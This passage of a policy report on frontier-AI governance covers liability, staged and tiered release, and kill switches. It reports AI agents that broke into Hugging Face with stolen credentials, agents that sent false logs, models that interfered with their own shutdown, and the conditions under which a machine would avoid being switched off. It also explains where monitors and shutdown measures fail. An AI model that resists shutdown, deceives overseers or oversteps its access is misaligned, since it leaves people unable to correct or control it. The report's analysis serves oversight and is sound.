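The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of respondents to its survey said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But firms had reason to answer their own regulator favourably, and the survey could not show that fewer things went wrong. Regulators have punished few managers under the regime. Bankers have complained mainly about paperwork and slow approvals, and in 2025 the government proposed to halve the administrative burden.

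One of the few punishments concerned technology. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not access their money. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances without checking them properly.

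An AI law could use the same design for decisions before release. Before a training run, a laboratory would have to name the executive responsible for isolating its test environments, and that person would have to show a regulator what checks they had made. Such a rule would have given somebody at OpenAI a personal reason to ask about the message board in June 2026. But the five years between TSB's failure and Abarca's fine are a long time in AI development, and the British regime works partly because a regulator already supervises the banks closely.

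### Which agent did it

A victim can sue only if somebody can connect the harm to a person or company. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article, explains why this is difficult with AI agents. Agents have no bodies, one model can run as thousands of copies, and a copy can start others or vanish when its task ends. The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which links an action to the humans behind it, from "thick" identification, which picks out one AI as a lasting unit with its own goals.

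Compensation requires only thin identification. The hospitalised patient does not need to know which copy of the agent approved the dose, as long as the pharmacy's records show that it was the pharmacy's agent. Thick identification matters for correcting or deterring the AI itself, because shutting down one copy will not fix the behaviour if it comes from weights that all the copies share.

Even basic identification of who is responsible can fail. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, so a log could have pointed to the credentials' owner. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Someone running an open-weight model on rented computers might never come forward, and no provider would have a record of what the model did.

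A register could require every agent to present an identifier tied to a company when it uses an outside service. This would help with honest deployers but not with escaped agents, which would be unlikely to present one. *How to Count AIs* suggests going further and placing agents inside a new kind of company that humans would own, AIs would run and victims could sue. But the owners could leave such a company with almost no money, so the law would also have to require it to hold enough to pay claims.

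### Reporting deadlines and whistleblowers

Reporting rules require a company to explain a harm before any court orders it to. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. In November Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended cutting California's 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

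The dates of the Hugging Face incident show what a shorter reporting deadline could achieve. If the deadline had run from the alert of 27 June, a 48-hour limit would have expired on 29 June, eleven days before the agents began breaking in. A 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, when the attack was nearly over. But the staff who saw the alert did not treat it as serious, and under SB 53 a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer can also count, under narrow conditions. A shorter deadline therefore needs a wider definition of a critical incident, or it will not start to run in cases like this one. The panel also recommended expanding what companies must report.

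When managers decide that an event is not an incident, an employee may be the only person who can tell outsiders. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees, mainly those who manage serious risks, for reporting such dangers. The panel would extend this protection to contractors and former employees. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect staff who report harmful conduct. They also asked it to stop the tests behind the breach until it could show they were safe.

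British banking has a precedent for making this a personal duty. In 2018 regulators fined Barclays chief executive Jes Staley £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague.

### Whether liability can bind before building

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and that reason can influence a decision to train. But the company must expect that victims will trace the harm to it, and it can never pay more than it has. Its expected bill is roughly

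p × q × min(H, A)

where p is the probability of the harm, q is the probability that victims can prove who caused it, H is the size of the harm and A is the most the company can pay. Suppose a training run has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, victims have an even chance of proving their case, and the company can pay $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected bill is 0.001 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $25 million. A company that thought only about its own money would spend at most a fortieth of what prevention is worth. For the prescription error, by contrast, the company can easily pay, so the incentive depends mostly on proof.

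In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a smaller accident that might have been a catastrophe. These damages would cover the part of the risk that the company could never have paid for. In the example, that part is 0.001 × $950 billion = $950 million. If the same carelessness had a 5% chance of causing a smaller, provable accident, the punitive damages would have to be $950 million / 0.05 = $19 billion. Such an award would probably not survive an appeal in the United States, where the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. For an accident that did $10 million of damage, nine times the compensation would be $90 million.

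Another response is to make insurance compulsory. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to inspect a laboratory before a training run and to charge more for poor isolation or weak monitoring. Insurers do this well when they have seen many similar accidents and when few customers claim at once. But frontier AI has little accident history, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary liability policies.

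Anthropic doubts that insurance would be enough. According to the nonprofits' complaint, the company's November filing with securities regulators warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) describes the October version as warning only that no single insurer may have the capacity. The difference matters because several insurers could share a risk that is too large for one. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without an upper limit, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

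The American nuclear industry pools its liability to cover more than any single insurer would. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to watch one another's safety. In exchange, the law caps what they owe, so the public bears the risk of any damage above the cap. A pool of five or six AI companies would have far fewer members, and a weakness shared by their models might put all of them in trouble.

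A legislature could also require a developer to set money aside, or prove that it has insurance, before it starts a training run above a certain size. Unlike ordinary liability, this could stop a model from being built, because a company that could do neither would not be allowed to start training. The requirement would favour rich companies, and no reserve would be large enough for harms on the scale that developers themselves describe. The main benefit would therefore be the inspection that an insurer or regulator carried out before accepting the risk.

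## Staged release

Before a release, developers, insurers and regulators can only estimate how much harm a model will do. In a staged release, the developer gives a few users access first and widens it as evidence comes in. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because testing has become less reliable. This is a reason to widen access slowly. But staging does not limit training, or what the developer's own staff and agents do with the model.

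### How it works

The developer first chooses users who have a good use for the model and something to lose by misusing it, such as companies that maintain important software. It limits what they can do, watches how they use the model, and decides in advance what would justify admitting more people. It also keeps the power to narrow access again. Unless these conditions are written down, a staged release only delays wider access. For example, the developer of a model that finds software flaws might promise in writing to admit a second group once maintainers have fixed four-fifths of the serious flaws that the first group reported, and to suspend the programme if anyone sells an exploit made with the model.

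The provider of a hosted model can separately adjust who gets access, which functions they can use, how much they can use them, and how closely it monitors their use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, lists similar controls, including identity checks, access tiers, and limits on the outside systems a model can reach. A provider can loosen one control while tightening another, for instance by admitting the public but blocking all hacking requests. Some limits are unrelated to safety, because providers also ration new models when they are short of computing capacity.

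### GPT-2 and the release gradient

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

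By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though its research partners had found that readers considered the model's text fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The lack of evidence could mean that the model was too weak to do much harm, or that people misused copies on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see them. The delay also did not prevent others from building a similar model. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

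Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, later described the options for releasing AI systems in general in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Toh and Jain summarise the gradient as six levels, from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights and fully open. Each step towards openness lets more outsiders study and adapt a model, and gives the developer less control over it. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage, so it could choose when to begin the next stage but could not withdraw weights it had already published.

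### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares this limited release to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. But because Anthropic hosted the model, the company could still cut off any user.

The programme for these organisations is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

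Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the model. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model is in practice at finding them. The jump in exploitation supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, since attackers need working exploits. The uncertainty about finding flaws is less encouraging for defenders, who mostly wanted help with that.

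On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people.

### What early access achieved

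Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had entered 7,349 of them in the ledger. Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, leaving 5,276. The ledger listed 217 of these as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had not yet reported the other 193. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

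The number of fixes had risen by only 15 since early September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At that rate, fixing the other 4,866 would take nearly 50 years. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. Garrity has separately traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. Either most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or defenders fixed them before attackers could use them.

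KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. In a survey, some partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, over 33,000 of them serious. But according to Drew Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, fewer than half of these partners disclosed how many they had patched. Outsiders therefore cannot judge this work, which may be the most useful part of the programme.

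Much of the delay comes from people having to check reports. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moves much of the work to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

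AI cannot yet reliably write the repairs either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to patch six complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### The general release of Fable 5

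On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict its use for hacking. Glasswing partners got the same underlying model without those safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by distillation, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to spot attacks spread over many requests.

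Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for rewards, and none found a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic believes it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks entirely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do large-scale harm. Its case for general release therefore depends on good monitoring as well as the classifiers. Three days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off both models temporarily.

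### Tiered access

Staged release usually ends with everyone having the same access, whereas tiered access permanently gives some users more than others. OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with $10 million in credits for defensive work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. OpenAI later gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. In October, Anthropic merged its similar programme for vetted security teams with Glasswing, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

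| Access | Who can get it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Ordinary work; safeguards block most hacking tasks |
| Defense Access | Operators of critical infrastructure, small security firms, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Respond to attacks, take malicious software apart, and analyse and confirm flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only, after a review lasting a few weeks | Also attack systems with the owner's permission, but not deploy ransomware or cause physical damage |
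| Specialized Access | Verified organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or flight software; Anthropic reviews them with the US government | Work with the fewest restrictions |

Anthropic tested the boundaries between tiers with simulated multi-step attacks. The safeguards stopped the general version at the first request every time and blocked Defense Access in 46 of 50 trials. They never blocked Red Team Access, which completed 34 of the 50 attacks, as many as the model completed without safeguards. Anthropic therefore relies almost entirely on vetting and monitoring to prevent customers in that tier from using the model for an ordinary intrusion. Drew Todd reports that members must let Anthropic retain their data, although the company plans an option to monitor them without retaining it.

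Under these programmes, the developer decides who qualifies. Toh and Jain want regulators or independent bodies to decide instead. Their proposal, MAIAM, sorts AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use systems for learning, even anonymously. Users would have to register for research and development systems, with stricter conditions for more capable ones. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and nobody could download the weights.

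The assigning body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. It would then apply the highest of the four resulting tiers, so a company could not get lighter rules for a powerful agent by calling it a teaching aid. If users can remove a system's safeguards, the body could move it up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence.

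A rule based on the highest rating is hard to game but could be very restrictive. Fable 5 might belong in the frontier tier if the assigning body tested it without its classifiers, and its general sale would then be illegal. If the body tested it with the classifiers on, the tier would depend on how well they resist attack. That can change with each new jailbreak, so the body would have to keep testing systems after assigning them a tier.

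### Restricting knowledge about cryptography

Developers can also stage the release of what their models discover. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Before the announcement, they told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

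The public now knows that the weaknesses exist, that the companies see no immediate threat, and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have them. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards also apply to the models their own staff use, which a staged release would normally leave unrestricted.

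Knowledge is harder to release in stages than access to a hosted model, because nobody can withdraw knowledge once it is out. Even announcing that a weakness exists gives attackers a reason to look for it. Saying too little also does harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, while a separate statement from the NSA and other federal offices denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

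By contrast, Anthropic had openly published another discovery on 30 November, a theoretical attack on some post-quantum schemes. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use today. Publishing such a result makes sense because researchers can check it and defenders have plenty of time to respond.

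Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, favours careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her point about discoveries spreading, but both are American companies at the frontier, so this doesn't show how soon an adversary would do the same. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

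The argument for continuing research is strongest when defenders can act on the findings. Here they can switch to the newer standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If a model broke a system that had no replacement, early discovery would help defenders much less, and the case for keeping the details secret would be stronger.

### Leaks, rivals and favoured firms

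Restricting access to a group works only if every member keeps outsiders out. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos in April, soon after its limited release. The risk grows as access widens. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 87% with 200.

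Rivals may also catch up before defenders have finished. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In August several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter urging people to use the "defenders' window" while it lasted (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had similar abilities, according to Sexton's memo.

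OpenAI's Astra followed in September, with its strongest hacking functions initially reserved for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Defenders keep some of their advantage as long as every company with such a model restricts it. A single company could end that advantage by publishing the weights of a comparable model without effective safeguards, and most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger would still be unfixed.

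The chosen firms gain a commercial advantage too. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that were not invited. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic has since made selection more systematic. Organisations, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, can now apply, and Anthropic aims to answer applicants for the broadest tier within days. But it still decides which companies get the advantage, and those companies are also its customers. Published criteria and a right to appeal to someone outside the company would reduce that power without opening the model to everyone.

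### Whether evidence decides the pace

A developer might widen access on schedule regardless of what early users find. OpenAI released a larger GPT-2 about every three months, and nothing it learned stopped the next release. Anthropic made general access to Mythos-level abilities conditional on safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, but it published no test for whether safeguards were good enough. On 2 June it wrote that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop" such safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards.

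On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. The safeguards it released with Fable 5 were deliberately broad and blocked some harmless work, so it seems to have given up precision to release sooner. In September, after customers complained about refusals, it adjusted the safeguards so that they would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity questions. Outsiders can't tell from those figures whether the classifiers had become more accurate or more lenient. They would need to know how many harmful requests got through before and after the change.

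Anthropic could instead have tied the general release to repairs, for example by waiting until maintainers had fixed half of the flaws it had reported to them. By the ledger's count, Fable 5 would still have been off the market in November, while OpenAI was selling a model with comparable abilities. A company acting alone is unlikely to accept such a condition. A regulator could impose it on every developer, but only for models they host within its jurisdiction. It would also have to make sure that maintainers had the money and staff to make the repairs.

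## How a running AI system can be shut down

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw access to it. The term "kill switch" covers any prepared means, technical or legal, of slowing, suspending or shutting down an AI system. The mildest measures affect one customer, and the strongest cut the power to a whole building. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) list what officials would need to know before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

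### From one account to the power supply

The times in this table are rough, because providers seldom publish theirs.

| Measure | Who can act | Time needed after a decision | What keeps running | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Provider | Seconds to minutes | The model for everyone else, and any other accounts the user has | One customer and that customer's own users |
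| Disable a function, such as web access | Provider, or the company using the model | Minutes to hours | All other functions | Work that needs the function |
| Slow the service | Provider | Minutes | Everything, at a lower rate | All users, especially those with urgent work |
| Revert to an earlier version | Provider | Hours to a day | The older model, including any faults both versions share | Products built around the newer version |
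| Stop the model everywhere | Provider, and any cloud company that also offers the model | Perhaps an hour or more | Other models, and programs that agents have already started | Every customer |
| Cut computing or power | Data-centre operator, cloud company or electricity utility | Minutes if the operator cooperates, far longer if not | Copies at other sites, and machines on backup power | Everyone who uses the site, including customers with no connection to the model |

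Providers have used most of the milder measures for ordinary faults. In July 2023 OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's web browsing because it could reproduce the full text of pages against their owners' wishes, while the rest of ChatGPT kept working. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation after long conversations produced disturbing replies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. Engineers took about a day to restore the previous version because they moved users over gradually to keep the service stable. Reverting helps only if the older version lacks the fault and is ready to run.

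The best-documented shutdown of a whole model took place in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to stop one. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* relays a *New York Times* report that executives had less than 90 minutes to comply. The company's other models kept running, so customers could switch to those. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic apparently had no quick and reliable way to separate them from other users. A provider could develop a way to do this before it receives such an order.

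Stopping a model during training disrupts fewer people than shutting it down after release, because no customers depend on it yet. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI mainly lost time as a result.

### Why one model has many switches

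A provider copies the weights of a popular model to computers in many data centres. Software then sends each request to a site with spare capacity. If an operator disconnects one building, the software sends that building's requests to another, and users may not notice. Engineers design the service this way so that a fire or a power cut doesn't interrupt it, but the design also keeps the model running when someone tries to shut it down one building at a time.

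It is usually quicker to block requests at the gateway, the software that checks a customer's account before passing a request on. But a model can have several gateways. Cloud companies sell access to some models through their own gateways, and the developer's staff and research agents may reach the model by an internal route. Stopping the model completely means closing all of these routes, including some that belong to other companies.

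Running a model also takes much less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the sites that can run a model are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that can train one. The paper describes a hypothetical firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking and runs it as an agent on rented computers. The developer's contract limits what the firm may build but gives the developer no way to turn the agent off. Only the firm or the data centre's operator can do that, and the agent has been sending the firm false logs. A later section covers copies that no cooperative company controls.

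### What an agent leaves behind

An agent includes both a model and ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes, and gives it credentials (the passwords and digital keys it needs to use other systems). When the provider stops the model, the agent cannot make new decisions, but its earlier decisions may continue to take effect.

Suppose an agent manages a company's servers and has scheduled a small program to delete old backups every night. That program doesn't need the model, so it will still run even if the provider has shut the model down everywhere. The agent itself may also keep working if the company has set up a second provider's model as a substitute. If the agent's credentials still work, it can resume its work once service returns.

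To shut down an agent, operators have to cancel its scheduled tasks, end its running programs and revoke its credentials. The order matters because an agent that can still create credentials may replace the ones it loses. Some credentials also remain valid until they expire, perhaps an hour later, even after operators revoke them, because the systems that accept them don't check with the issuer. Stopping OpenAI's agents would also not have made the secrets they had read safe again.

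Commercial tools now combine some of these steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. Such a tool can block only known credentials. Colgan and colleagues name unknown credentials and accounts as the main reason blocking might fail, and agents have already acquired some without their operators' knowledge.

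### How soon somebody acts

OpenAI now uses an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, according to Axios. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Before this change, staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June 2026. OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

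OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. In early September, it told two members of Congress that its engineers were still developing this capability (Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026). False alarms are one obstacle. If a monitor checks 100,000 agent tasks a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will stop 100 harmless tasks daily, and staff will be tempted to make it less sensitive.

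Monitors also miss some misbehaviour, and the 30-minute rule has no effect on an agent that the monitor doesn't catch. Anthropic tested the monitor it used for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often the monitor catches ordinary misbehaviour.

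### Cutting the network or the power

If the developer and the data centre's operator can't or won't act, others could try to cut the site off from the internet. They would have to reach every company that connects it, because a single missed connection could keep the agent online. Colgan and colleagues put cutting the electricity last in their sequence of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

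Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not shut it down. Data centres have batteries that keep the machines on until diesel generators start, and the generators often have enough fuel for a day or more. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The US government relied on this ability in July, when officials told East Coast sites to use their generators so that residents could run air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Some developers are building permanent power plants on site (Vincent 2026, *Power First*), so disconnecting those sites from the grid may barely affect them.

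An operator inside the building can switch off the generators too, so cutting the power is difficult mostly when outsiders have to do it against the operator's will. US officials also lack a quick legal way to do so (see the next section). Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system that its developer can't stop and that runs on known hardware. A power cut will probably fail if an agent can move to other computers faster than people can find it and issue an order.

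They also warn against assuming that the milder measures are unlikely to all fail together. A single capable system could deceive or pressure the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring, and take over the computers that would carry out the order.

### Controls on the chips

Data-centre operators can already turn off individual servers remotely through a small management computer built into each one. Some AI chips can also send cryptographic proof that they are genuine and running approved software. Neither feature lets an outsider shut down a chip against its owner's wishes.

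In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid "operating license", a signed digital permission. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but, according to CNAS, would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to such chips would also have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips had the mechanism. Chips already in use would lack it unless their makers could add it through a software update that owners accepted.

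The length of a chip's licence determines how quickly the issuer can shut the chip down. If licences last a week, a chip can run for up to seven days after the issuer decides not to renew. Hourly licences would cut that to at most an hour, but if the licensing service failed for longer than that, every chip that depended on it could stop, including those running hospital software.

A licensing system would also be a target. Somebody who stole the issuer's signing keys could keep banned chips running, and somebody who disrupted the issuer could shut down lawful ones. A government could also threaten to shut down another country's chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers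 found serious flaws. Requiring several independent organisations to sign each licence would make forgery harder but add ways for renewal to fail. This risk is easier to justify for a few very large training clusters than for every chip that serves customers.

### The off-switch game

A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, examines when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

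Their machine is considering an action that is worth U to a human. It wants whatever is good for the human but is uncertain about U. It can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and leaving the switch to the human. A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and switches the machine off when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth

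E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over everything the machine thinks possible. If the machine decides alone, it has to accept or reject the good and bad possibilities together, so the best it can do is

max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is never worth less than this, and it is worth more whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a machine is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the machine acts without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it defers to the human, who blocks the action when it is bad, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the machine does better by leaving the human in control of the off switch.

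Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

The value of deferring falls below 4 when e is greater than 1/3, and the machine then does better by ignoring the human. This threshold is lower for a more confident machine. If the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is worse than acting once the human errs more than about 2% of the time. The incentive to accept shutdown is therefore weakest in a machine that is very sure its action is good, even if it is wrong.

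The result depends on strong assumptions: the machine's only goal is to serve the human's interests, its uncertainty is realistic, waiting for an answer has no downside, and the human knows what the action is worth. Carey (2018) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programmer's error in the machine's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. They found that even a machine helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid shutdown, since it may have information the human lacks. This objection seems especially relevant to frontier systems, which often work faster than people can follow.

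Developers don't build current language models to calculate U, and the game doesn't guarantee that these models will behave like its machine. In 2026, published tests of 13 models found that some interfered with their own shutdown, one in up to 97% of trials.

Some developers therefore make accepting shutdown a rule. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published for comment in September 2026, prohibits them from resisting correction or shutdown. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, contains a similar rule, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. The off-switch game can't fully justify these rules, because they apply even when a model is confident that the human is making a mistake. The rules are also only aims for training, so a developer has to test whether a model follows them, and should put the switch where the model can't reach it.

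### What a credible drill would test

Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". No frontier developer seems to have published the results of a full shutdown drill. Publicly documented exercises have mostly tested how people communicate and make decisions. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes the first US government exercise with AI companies, held at Microsoft's offices in June 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that it lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. Participants practised sharing information but did not practise shutting down a model.

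Other exercises come closer to simulating a loss of control. The research organisation RAND has simulated meetings of top US security officials during an AI crisis, and IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario built on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory. Deciding when to act is a recurring difficulty. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, a major topic was when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis. The government in that scenario had funded the model's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting its own failure. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend agreed escalation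 procedures and regular exercises.

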